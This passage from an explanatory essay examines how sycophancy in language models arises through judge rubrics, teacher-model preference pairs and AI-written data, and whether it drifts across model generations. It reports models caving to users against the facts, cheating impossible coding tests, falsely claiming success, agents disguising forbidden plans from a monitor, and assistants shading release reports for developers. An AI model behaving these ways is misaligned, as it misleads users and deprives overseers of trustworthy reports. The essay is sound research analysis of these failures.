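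The experiment compares a rubric that favours validation with one that favours correction, which is not quite the same as comparing more of a value with less of it. A different writer could have defined supportiveness to include telling people about their mistakes. The problem arose when a model wrote marking instructions from the name of a decent value, and developers who delegate that step could make the same mistake.

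When the team repeated the experiment with 20 values chosen at random, the effects went in both directions. Stressing self-expression or context-awareness increased inappropriate agreement relative to the opposite rubric, while stressing intellectual objectivity or clinical precision reduced it. Some of these rubrics also unexpectedly reward validation. For example, the one for environmental consciousness favours answers that affirm an environmentally minded user's framing even when the scientific evidence is contested. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude only that rubrics can have this effect, and decline to estimate how common or how large it is in deployed systems.

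A developer who read these rubrics before training would probably notice the problem, but reading the data helps much less when the tendency to please comes from the models that write the answers.

### What a student model learns from its teachers

Blank and colleagues studied this in OLMo 3's 7-billion-parameter model. They gave it 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly and objected to each answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and 32% of the time after preference training by direct preference optimisation.

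Almost half of the preference pairs came from a simple method that needs no judge. A large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred answer to each request, and a very small one from the same family, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected answer. The method relies on the larger model's answer being better, which it usually is. But the larger model was also 22.5 times as likely to give in to an objection.

After training on these pairs alone, OLMo 3 gave in 35% of the time. With the labels swapped, so that the small model's answers counted as preferred, it gave in 0.6% of the time. Training on only the pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged produced less than half of the original increase.

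The explanation depends on what the training can infer from such pairs. If one model C writes every preferred answer and another model R writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is, up to a constant scale,

$$r(y) = \ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

where *p*(*y*) is the probability that a model would write answer *y*. Anything that C is more likely to write than R therefore earns a higher reward, whatever the subject. If C gives in 22.5 times as often as R, giving in has a reward advantage of roughly ln 22.5, or about 3.1, even if no pair in the data shows a model giving in. The student learns to be more like C and less like R, and this includes differences that the developer never thought about.

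Blank and colleagues tested this by training 15 students on answers from different pairs of teachers. The log ratio of the teachers' rates of giving in accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Six other training methods that contrast preferred and rejected answers had at least as strong an effect as direct preference optimisation. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone had less than half the effect, as we would expect if the student mainly learns from the difference between its teachers.

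They also looked for open sycophancy in the data and didn't find it. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and only 11 in the whole dataset included a factual correction by the user. The assistant didn't wrongly back down in any of those 11. About 6% of preferred answers and 6% of rejected ones agreed with a stance the user had taken, so the student couldn't have learned a general rule that agreeing answers are preferred. This mechanism differs from the one Shapira and colleagues describe, in which raters reward agreement and training amplifies it. Removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible did not solve the problem.

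One weakness of the study is that larger models usually differ from smaller ones in both ability and readiness to give in. The student might have learned to pay closer attention to the user's latest message, which small models often handle badly, and giving in could be a side effect. Swapping the labels doesn't settle this, because it teaches the student to copy a weak model's inattention as well as its stubbornness. A cleaner test would use two copies of the same model, one retrained to give in, with everything else equal. The study also covers only factual questions and students with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it doesn't show that praise or moral validation spreads the same way.

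The results look quite different from those of Yang and colleagues, who tested the same OLMo 3 model and found that preference training raised its rate of abandoning correct answers only from 60.5% to 63.8%. Their test used longer arguments, including invented citations, and the model already gave in most of the time before preference training. Such a test may not easily detect a new willingness to yield to "Are you sure?". Whether preference training looks like a minor influence or the main one therefore depends largely on the test.

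In both teams' tests, preference training slightly reduced how often Tülu 3, another open model from the Allen Institute, gave in to user objections. An AI judge had selected all of its preference pairs from answers by a varied pool of models. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with pairs from the two Qwen models, preference training more than doubled how often the model gave in. In these two open models, at least, the choice of teachers did more harm than the AI judge. Blank and colleagues suggest pairing teachers that are about equally sycophantic, or having a judge choose among many models, so that no single teacher's habits dominate.

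A judge's labels can also transmit a trait, though the clearest demonstration is artificial. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a small model, the student, write five continuations for each list of numbers it was given. A second copy of the same model acted as judge, with instructions that it loved a particular animal, such as cats. The judge preferred the continuation whose probability rose most under those instructions, compared with neutral instructions. Although the numbers had nothing to do with animals, training on the judge's preferences made the student more likely to name cats as its favourite animal, and less likely when the researchers reversed the preferences.

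The effect was weak for pandas, and in some cases it grew stronger after a second round, in which the judge assessed the trained student's new answers. Magistrali and colleagues used the judge's internal probabilities for the main experiment, whereas developers often rely on a judge's written verdicts. Their judge also chose by its bias alone rather than by quality. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that an ordinary judge passes on sycophancy, but it does show that a developer can't rule out transfer just because the student wrote its own harmless answers and the judge only picked between them.

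### Example answers written by AI models

Teacher models also write many of the example answers that developers use to train a model before preference training begins. Yang and colleagues concluded that most sycophancy is already present by then. They acknowledge that frontier models wrote a sizeable part of those examples, and that these models had already gone through preference training. If the frontier models became sycophantic during that training, their examples could make a new model sycophantic before it learns from any ratings.

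To find out which training data might encourage sycophancy, the team recorded each model's internal activations when its answer agreed with the user and when it didn't. The average difference between the two is a direction in the model's activations. Adding this direction to SmolLM3's activations raised its sycophancy score, assigned by another model, from 23 to 50 out of 100. Tülu 3's score rose from 22 to 42. OLMo 3's barely moved, so the method is less trustworthy for that model.

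They then measured how strongly each dataset activated the pattern. On average, example answers and preference data activated it about equally, but the models had trained on 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference pairs. For every model, the four datasets that activated the pattern most strongly were collections of example answers.

As a first check on where this came from, Yang and colleagues scored the Stanford Human Preferences data, which Reddit users wrote. It scored lower than the example answers and the preference data for all three models. AI-written text passing on sycophancy could explain this, but so could Reddit users being less cheerful than chatbots. The highest-scoring examples tended to contain words such as "glad" and "pleased" and to describe named people, so the measure may partly reflect tone or subject.

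No experiment described here traces a preference from human raters to a teacher trained on their ratings, and then to a student trained on the teacher's answers. Blank and colleagues show that a student can come to resemble its teachers, but they don't establish why Qwen3-32B gives in so readily. It may have learned this from ratings or from its own teachers, or it may be better than a small model at detecting disagreement.

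### What a written standard can add

A written standard can record what people concluded after months of argument, whereas a thumbs-up records how one person felt about one answer. An AI judge can apply the standard to answers that users enjoyed as well as to ones they disliked. It could also mark down bad answers that users may never regret, such as one that encouraged a man in his belief that his colleagues are watching him.

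The two companies whose assistants feature most in this research have published such standards. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to avoid sycophancy and not to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's real interest. Anthropic accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their skills. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good rather than out of compulsion.

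OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, has a rule against sycophancy: the assistant should give the same facts however the user phrases the question, and it shouldn't change its position just to agree. When someone asks for criticism of their work, it should test their ideas firmly instead of just praising them. In a 2025 revision, OpenAI added that the assistant should support people's ties to others and avoid fostering isolation or emotional reliance. Anthropic's wording comes closer to making reflective endorsement the standard, but OpenAI's sycophancy rule is easier to check, because a judge can compare the facts in two answers without predicting what anyone will think later.

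A judge applying Anthropic's standard would have to estimate, roughly as Christiano's Arthur does, what a person would approve of after thinking it over. It could base that estimate only on the conversation and what it had already learned about people. It couldn't have determined from the sister's message to her brother that one paragraph was a guess. But it could still have given a higher mark to an answer asking her how she knew, since that question is useful whether or not the accusation is true.

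The considered view in these texts is also the company's, whereas reflective endorsement is the user's. Coyne notes that the wording of a question can imply which role the raters have. Raters asked "Which best fits company policy?" are applying the designers' standards, while raters asked whether most people would find an answer offensive are serving as evidence about other people. An AI judge with a written standard is clearly applying the designers' standards. It isn't a representative sample of the public, so on Coyne's account it has no authority to settle what users should get, and replacing human raters with it gives the developer more control over those decisions.

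This trade is reasonable when the user's claim is plainly false, since nobody is entitled to have a myth about muscle and fat confirmed. It is harder to defend for the bereaved man who wanted comfort, or for someone who has decided they want their instructions carried out without comment. A standard based on what the user would endorse can accommodate both, but only if the judge recognises such cases and doesn't treat every soft answer as a fault.

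Some evidence suggests that training on a written standard can lower sycophancy, and the most direct comes from the Meta experiment. Rubrics that favoured correction reduced inappropriate agreement to 36.93%, about 1 percentage point below the neutral judge's result, and 19 of the 20 models trained on them came in below the neutral rate. That is a small reduction for rubrics that explicitly told the judge to reward disagreement when the user was wrong. Less flattery would be no improvement if the models also became more likely to challenge people who were right, and the experiment can't rule this out because none of its test messages made a valid claim.

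Evidence about the companies' own texts is weaker. Anthropic has reported less sycophancy in successive generations of Claude, but each generation also differs in size, data and training methods, so we can't tell whether the constitution caused the decline. Anthropic also tried to build a similar standard into a reward, using a preference model for helpful, honest and harmless answers. When Sharma and colleagues tested this model, it neither reduced nor substantially increased disempowering answers.

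A company could learn more by training two copies of a model that differ only in whether the judge's standard includes the passages on flattery and reliance. It could then give both copies to users and ask them a few weeks later what they think of the answers they received. Their verdicts would show whether the judge had predicted their considered views or only applied the company's views. Outside graders would still have to check for false beliefs.

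## Successive models: is there a drift toward immediate satisfaction?

Language models now grade answers, write training examples and do some of the research for later models. If they favour pleasing answers, this bias could build up over several generations. According to this drift hypothesis, each generation passes on some of its bias towards immediate approval through its feedback, and each new round of training adds more.

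### A toy model

In the simplest version, the bias of the next model is

$$b_{n+1} = k\,b_n + e$$

where *b*ₙ is the bias of generation *n*, *k* is the share of it that feedback passes on, and *e* is what new training adds. Bias could be, for example, how many percentage points more often a model gives the pleasing answer than its users would endorse on reflection. The table starts from an unbiased model and sets *e* at 2. The numbers are invented, although the validating rubrics in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment also added about 2 points compared with a neutral judge.

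| Share passed on (*k*) | Start | 1st generation | 2nd | 3rd | 10th | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4.0 | levels off at 4 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 13.0 | levels off at 20 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 2 | 4.2 | 6.6 | 31.9 | grows without limit |

When *k* is below 1, bias levels off at *e*/(1 − *k*). When *k* is above 1, bias keeps growing until, in practice, the model gives the pleasing answer whenever it can.

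It is hard to tell from the first few generations which case applies. After three generations, the bias is 5.4 if *k* is 0.9 and 6.6 if *k* is 1.1, a difference that would be hard to detect with many sycophancy tests. Falling scores don't rule out inheritance either. If the first model has a bias of 10 and *k* is 0.5, the next three models have biases of 7, 5.5 and 4.75. Each inherits half of the previous model's bias and adds 2 points, but the total falls because it started above the level where it settles.

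None of the studies of AI-generated feedback described earlier estimates *k*. Blank and colleagues showed that students grew more like one teacher and less like another, but the study covered a single step of training, and the students learned from the difference between two teachers. To estimate *k*, a developer could train two successors that differ only in their judge. If judges with biases of 5 and 15 produced successors with biases of 6 and 11, *k* would be (11 − 6)/(15 − 5), or 0.5, and *e* would be 3.5. The developer could then use those successors as the next judges to see whether *k* stays the same.

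### Comparing released models

Without such an experiment, the evidence comes from testing older and newer models side by side. Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, tested 18 models from six developers on 18 dimensions of behaviour. Each question was a short passage with four blanks, three of which were decoys. The options for the fourth ran from one end of a dimension to the other in five steps. On 14 of the dimensions, one end counts as a fault, and five of those faults are kinds of sycophancy, such as deferring to authority or to the user's moral views.

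The audit included four changes from one major version to the next.

| Developer | Older and newer model | Dimensions on which the newer model showed less of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | 7 of 8 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 of 8 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 8 |
| xAI | Grok 3 mini, Grok 4 Fast | 4 of 6 |

The newer model did better in 26 of 30 comparisons. Bosnjakovic calculates about a 3 in 100,000 probability of this happening by chance, but the calculation treats the 30 comparisons as independent. They come from only four pairs of models, and a model that resists one kind of pressure will often resist others. If each pair counts once, the newer model would be ahead on most dimensions in all four pairs by chance up to one time in 16.

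The count also doesn't reflect the size of each improvement. On sycophancy about facts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 1.36 on the five-point scale and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 1.32. Haiku is a smaller class of model than Sonnet, so the two differ in tier as well as generation. The larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.39, slightly worse than the older Sonnet. Each model answered the questions only once, so differences this small could easily be noise.

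Three smaller updates within a generation, such as GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, showed no trend. The newer model did better in 12 of 22 comparisons. Bosnjakovic suggests that the improvement between major versions may come from developers' growing investment in training after the initial language modelling, but did not test this. Nor has anyone checked whether scores on these questions predict how the models behave elsewhere. Choosing among five written options is quite different from writing a reply, where a model can please someone by leaving something out.

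A second audit found no steady improvement among smaller open models. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, followed four families, Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, through three generations each. They used five tests covering common misconceptions, social stereotypes, toxic language and the refusal of requests. Scores changed by an average of 8 percentage points from one generation to the next, 3.6 times what their calculation of random variation would predict. The newer model did worse in 19 of 40 comparisons (47.5%).

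On the test of common misconceptions, accuracy fell by an average of 3.1 points per generation. The drop from Qwen2 (51.3%) to Qwen2.5 (24.7%) accounts for the whole decline. Without that pair, accuracy rose by an average of about 0.3 points.

None of the five tests includes a user who states a mistaken belief or hopes for praise, so the audit provides no direct evidence about sycophancy. All of the models had 12 billion parameters or fewer, and Fan and colleagues used non-standard versions of four of the tests. The audit gives good support for their narrower conclusion that a good score for one model does not guarantee a good score for the next model of the same name.

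Neither audit identifies which models supplied feedback, examples or research for which others. GPT-5 is newer than GPT-4.1, but that alone doesn't mean GPT-4.1 contributed to it in any of these ways, which is what matters for drift. Anthropic's data are also hard to interpret, because its reported decline in sycophancy coincided with the unexplained rise in potentially distorting conversations.

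### What falling scores can miss

Sycophancy tests usually have a user state something false and check whether the model agrees. A model could pass all of them and still tell the sister that her message to her brother is fair, because she never stated a belief that could be checked. Developers can therefore train models to stop agreeing with false statements while other ways of pleasing people become more common.

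Suppose a model's bias consists of blunt agreement, which the developer measures, and convenient omissions, which nobody measures. Over three generations, corrections reduce blunt agreement from 10 points to 6, 4 and then 3, while omissions rise from 0 to 3.5, as in the first row of the earlier table. The developer's chart shows an improvement of 7 points, but total bias has fallen by only 3.5, and omissions now make up more than half of what remains.

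Research on other faults shows that an overall score can miss changes in particular behaviours. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, deliberately made two open models worse by training them on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, two kinds clearly changed, but the overall score did not. This is partly because a 10-point change in one of seven equally weighted measures moves their average by only 1.4 points.

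One of the two models could reason in writing before it answered. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained entirely on correct advice until more than three-quarters of the advice in its training data was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice grew. A developer who tested only the default setting would have missed this decline, which a customer could encounter by turning reasoning off to save money. The main experiments covered self-interest, acceptance of human oversight and harmful requests rather than sycophancy, so it remains unknown whether reasoning also hides a growing tendency to flatter.

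Kaplan also cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that had learned to cheat on its coding tasks. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it look well behaved in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when it carried out tasks as an agent.

Comparing two generations with the same AI judge removes some errors, because a judge that is too strict with both models will still rank them correctly. But Kaplan points out that this fails when the judge is blind to the whole change. A judge that scores comforting omissions as politeness would give full marks to a successor that omits more.

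### How much of the next model AI systems build

The share of this work that AI systems do has grown quickly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes frontier models as already helping to develop their successors. By June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that in August Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this figure, so any tendency of those models to report welcome progress could affect it.

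A model could pass on a preference for flattery by grading its successor's answers, choosing the successor's training data or judging whether the successor is safe to release, but writing code for it doesn't necessarily have this effect. The percentages don't separate these kinds of work, so they are better evidence of the opportunity for drift than of its size.

Some work aims to reduce sycophancy. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, presented an automated agent that lowered the rate of sycophancy and other failures in language models with little human help. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried something similar on ten failures, including deception, hallucination and sycophancy. They defined sycophancy as "caving to a user's stated belief instead of holding the truth". This definition covers giving in to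 a user who insists that muscle turns into fat, but not praising a chapter because its writer wants praise.

For each failure, five agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents could see one another's results, but they could not use the benchmark questions or train the small model on answers from a stronger one. Their target was the share of the possible improvement that they achieved:

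$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

A model that goes from 0.60 to 0.70 closes a quarter of the gap to 1.00. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares across the benchmarks, which drops to zero if one benchmark fails to improve. This discouraged methods that improved results on one benchmark and neglected the others.

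For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw. The chosen methods usually reduced the failure in Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in staged multi-turn conversations. They outperformed the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, although those researchers had at most a day and could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

Chen and colleagues made partial progress on sycophancy. In experiments that removed parts of their system to see which mattered, the complete versions used for comparison closed 23% and 29% of the gap. They also ran a variant that accepted only unusual methods. Its winning method for sycophancy scored at least as well as the ordinary one on the benchmarks the agents were optimising, but worse in the Petri audit. This single case shows that equal or better scores on the chosen tests can accompany worse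 behaviour in longer conversations.

Another experiment comes closer to having one generation of models train the next. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples, and the model trained on them scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

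This is the best evidence here that an imperfect model can improve a stronger one, but Petri was an independent check only in the experiments on small models, where the agents never saw its results. In this case Sonnet was optimising the Petri score itself, and the winner was the highest of more than 50 noisy results, so 65% probably overstates the improvement somewhat. The score also combines ten failures, so two models with similar totals could differ considerably in sycophancy.

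People had decided in advance which failures mattered and how to measure them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to improve without a benchmark. They suggest training a model to predict the next generation's failures from those of earlier generations, and building a system that turns a few examples of a newly noticed failure into a test. Either would let developers measure more kinds of failure, though the second still requires someone to notice the failure first.

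### Telling developers what they want to hear

An assistant's bias can also affect its successor by weakening developers' oversight, even if the assistant supplies none of the successor's training data. Suppose a developer asks an assistant to assess whether a new model is ready for release. Because developers have tended to rate optimistic reports more highly, the assistant mentions a worrying result only in its last paragraph. The developer approves the model, but would have sent it back for more work after reading a franker report.

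In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced AI systems, make an argument that covers this case. They consider a programme in which one generation of AI agents works with human researchers to assess whether the next is *scheming*, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden objective. If the assessment is favourable, the new agents assess the generation after them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that the programme could approve a dangerous system even if no agent tries to sabotage the programme.

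Much of this research has no clear test of correctness, so someone has to judge, for example, how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one. When people systematically misjudge such questions, training agents on their approval teaches the agents to produce work that looks right, and the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

Suppose an agent's reports contain 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 95% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, leaving 4 obvious and 18 subtle. If the developer then trains the agent to avoid the errors reviewers caught, the training covers 76 obvious errors and only 2 subtle ones. The agent's next reports will look much cleaner, and reviewers may reasonably start to trust it more, although it makes nearly as many subtle errors as before.

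Another problem is that many reports may rest on the same evidence. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that a successor is scheming, and each of ten favourable papers would halve those odds on its own. The probability falls to about 0.1% if the papers are independent, but only to 33% if they all rest on the same evidence. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to overlap more than human research does, because the agents share training data and sometimes the same internal weights. Agents trained with the same reward model also inherit its biases. Asking a second copy of an assistant to confirm the first one's optimistic report would provide little reassurance.

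Bowkis and colleagues support the argument with examples of models misreporting or gaming their work, including two from 2026 system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. A false report of success is close to telling a developer what they want to hear. But impossible tasks are an extreme case, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

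The automated researchers sometimes misled their reviewers as well. Chen and colleagues' monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 proposed methods (2.4%) for cheating. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method to get a luckier score, but eight had tried to disguise a forbidden plan. One considered copying the style of the sycophancy test and planned to defend this as a "generic pressure pattern". The reviewer was an AI model, and the agents seem to have aimed for higher scores rather than approval. The monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, the model that powered the agents, so it may have missed deceptions that this model is poor at recognising.

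Bowkis and colleagues argue their case without testing it, and their concern is convincing errors in general rather than flattery of developers. In the closest experiment, an earlier one by Wen and colleagues, people checked answers to reading questions and short programs, not a report on a new model. To test the narrower claim about flattery, researchers could give an assistant the same evaluation results with two different requests, one from a developer who hopes to release the model on Friday and one from a developer who suspects something is wrong with it. If the assistant's verdict differs between the two requests, it is telling developers what they want to hear.

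Bowkis and colleagues argue partly that learning from mistakes after release is dangerous, since a scheming system might do irreversible harm first. This applies less to ordinary sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days and lost little by having to try again. Trial and error can correct flattery that people notice and dislike, but it helps much less when a successor pleases both its users and its developers.

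### Christiano's case for self-correction

Paul Christiano anticipated the drift hypothesis in 2017. In *Corrigibility*, he wrote that an agent normally prefers to build other agents that share its preferences. If it has learned a distorted version of what its overseer wants, its successors may inherit the distortion, or make it worse if they also fail to pass on their values correctly.

Christiano thought a *corrigible* agent would be different. In his broad sense, such an agent helps people find and correct their mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. It also tries to make its successors share the overseer's preferences rather than its own. Even with only a rough idea of those preferences, it can infer that the overseer would like the next system to have a better one. He therefore expected small errors to shrink over time, and described a "broad basin of attraction" around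 acceptable behaviour.

The toy model can represent this if *k* depends on how biased the current model is. Let *k* be 0.5 when bias is below 10 and 1.1 when it is above, with *e* still at 2. A model that starts at 8 has successors at 6 and then 5, while one that starts at 12 has successors at 15.2 and then 18.7. Christiano's hope requires the first capable systems to start below such a threshold. He accepts that drift large enough to disrupt corrigibility would not correct itself.

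He was optimistic because an agent doesn't need a precise model of a person to predict that they would object to being misled. He also expected these predictions to improve as systems became more capable.

Some later evidence fits this view. When people are asked what they want from AI in general, they tend to put truthfulness first, and a model can learn that as easily as it learns that they enjoy praise. Sonnet 5's work on the early Opus model shows that a system can reduce faults in another system even when it has the same faults. But Christiano described an agent that wants what its overseer would approve of after reflection. Training on immediate ratings may instead produce an agent that wants high ratings, and it would have no reason to prefer a successor that gets fewer of them.

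Christiano's Arbital essay on approval-directed agents mentions this danger. An overseer may rate some actions highly because they don't understand them, and an agent that maximises ratings might seek out those actions. He hoped to avoid this by having approval also guide each step of the agent's internal reasoning, so that the agent wouldn't look for errors to exploit. The essay also claims that people will soon notice a badly specified agent, though they may not if the overseer approves of actions that conceal the mistake. An overseer might do this unknowingly every time they reward a reassuring report, even if they wouldn't deliberately approve of flattery that conceals a mistake.

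### Errors that nobody reports

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* replies to Christiano. The essay accepts that developers can test a system, find its faults and fix them with the system's help, but objects that they quickly fix the visible problems and then have nothing left to work on.

It compares AI development to building a new kind of cargo ship that the builder can test only on a lake. Leaks and drag are easy to find there, but even fixing every fault that appears on the lake won't show how the ship will cope with an ocean storm after ten years of wear. A shipbuilder can at least calculate the force of waves and test the strength of each part. Developers of language models have no comparable theory of how training will affect behaviour in distant circumstances. They can add examples of a fault to the training data and see it disappear from their tests without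 knowing whether they removed its cause.

The essay gives the example of someone who knows a mentor's blind spots well and can avoid everything the mentor would notice while still doing things the mentor would reject on reflection. A model that learned from ratings could behave in much the same way without any plan to deceive, because its raters penalised only the faults they saw.

Correcting visible faults from one model to the next eventually removes most of them. Errors that raters like may never be corrected, because a comforting wrong answer earns a thumbs-up and becomes an example for the next model to learn from. The feedback record then contains no evidence that anything needs correcting.

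The essay concludes that this approach to building very capable AI is almost certain to fail, but the evidence on sycophancy can't support a claim nearly that strong. The conclusion rests on an attempt to list hidden flaws that could survive testing, and the essay admits that this can produce far-fetched flaws and exaggerate the risk. It also concedes that each fault developers fix improves the odds somewhat. Its argument concerns systems at least as capable as human researchers, which could recognise tests and hide their aims. Today's flattery is often easier to find. Raters will not report an error they enjoy, but other people still can. Reddit users exposed flattery by presenting their own work as someone else's, and researchers have built tests for it.

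### The outside checks each side needs

If Christiano is right, a model with some bias will help to produce a less biased successor, including in ways that nobody has specifically tested. To check this, developers would need measures that they don't use for training or for choosing which model to release. Petri was such a measure in Chen and colleagues' experiments on small models, but not in the Opus experiment. The measures would also have to stay fixed over several generations. If each new model helps to rewrite the test or replaces the old judge, measured bias could fall just because the standard changed.

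If the opposing view is right, familiar sycophancy scores will improve while people's later judgements do not. Researchers could test this by giving users answers from old and new models without saying which is which, and asking them to rate the answers immediately and again some weeks later. If the newer model scored higher than the older one on the first rating but not on the second, that would be evidence of drift towards immediate satisfaction. Independent graders would still have to check for false beliefs.

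Claims about a successor's quality need a check by people who did not rely on the assistant's own report. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal tests, including tests for sycophancy, on each other's public models (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). A rival has less reason than the developer to welcome good results. But both companies train on human approval and use AI systems in their research, so they could share blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues propose a more demanding exercise, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. Because the first team knows where the errors are, it can count how many the second team missed.
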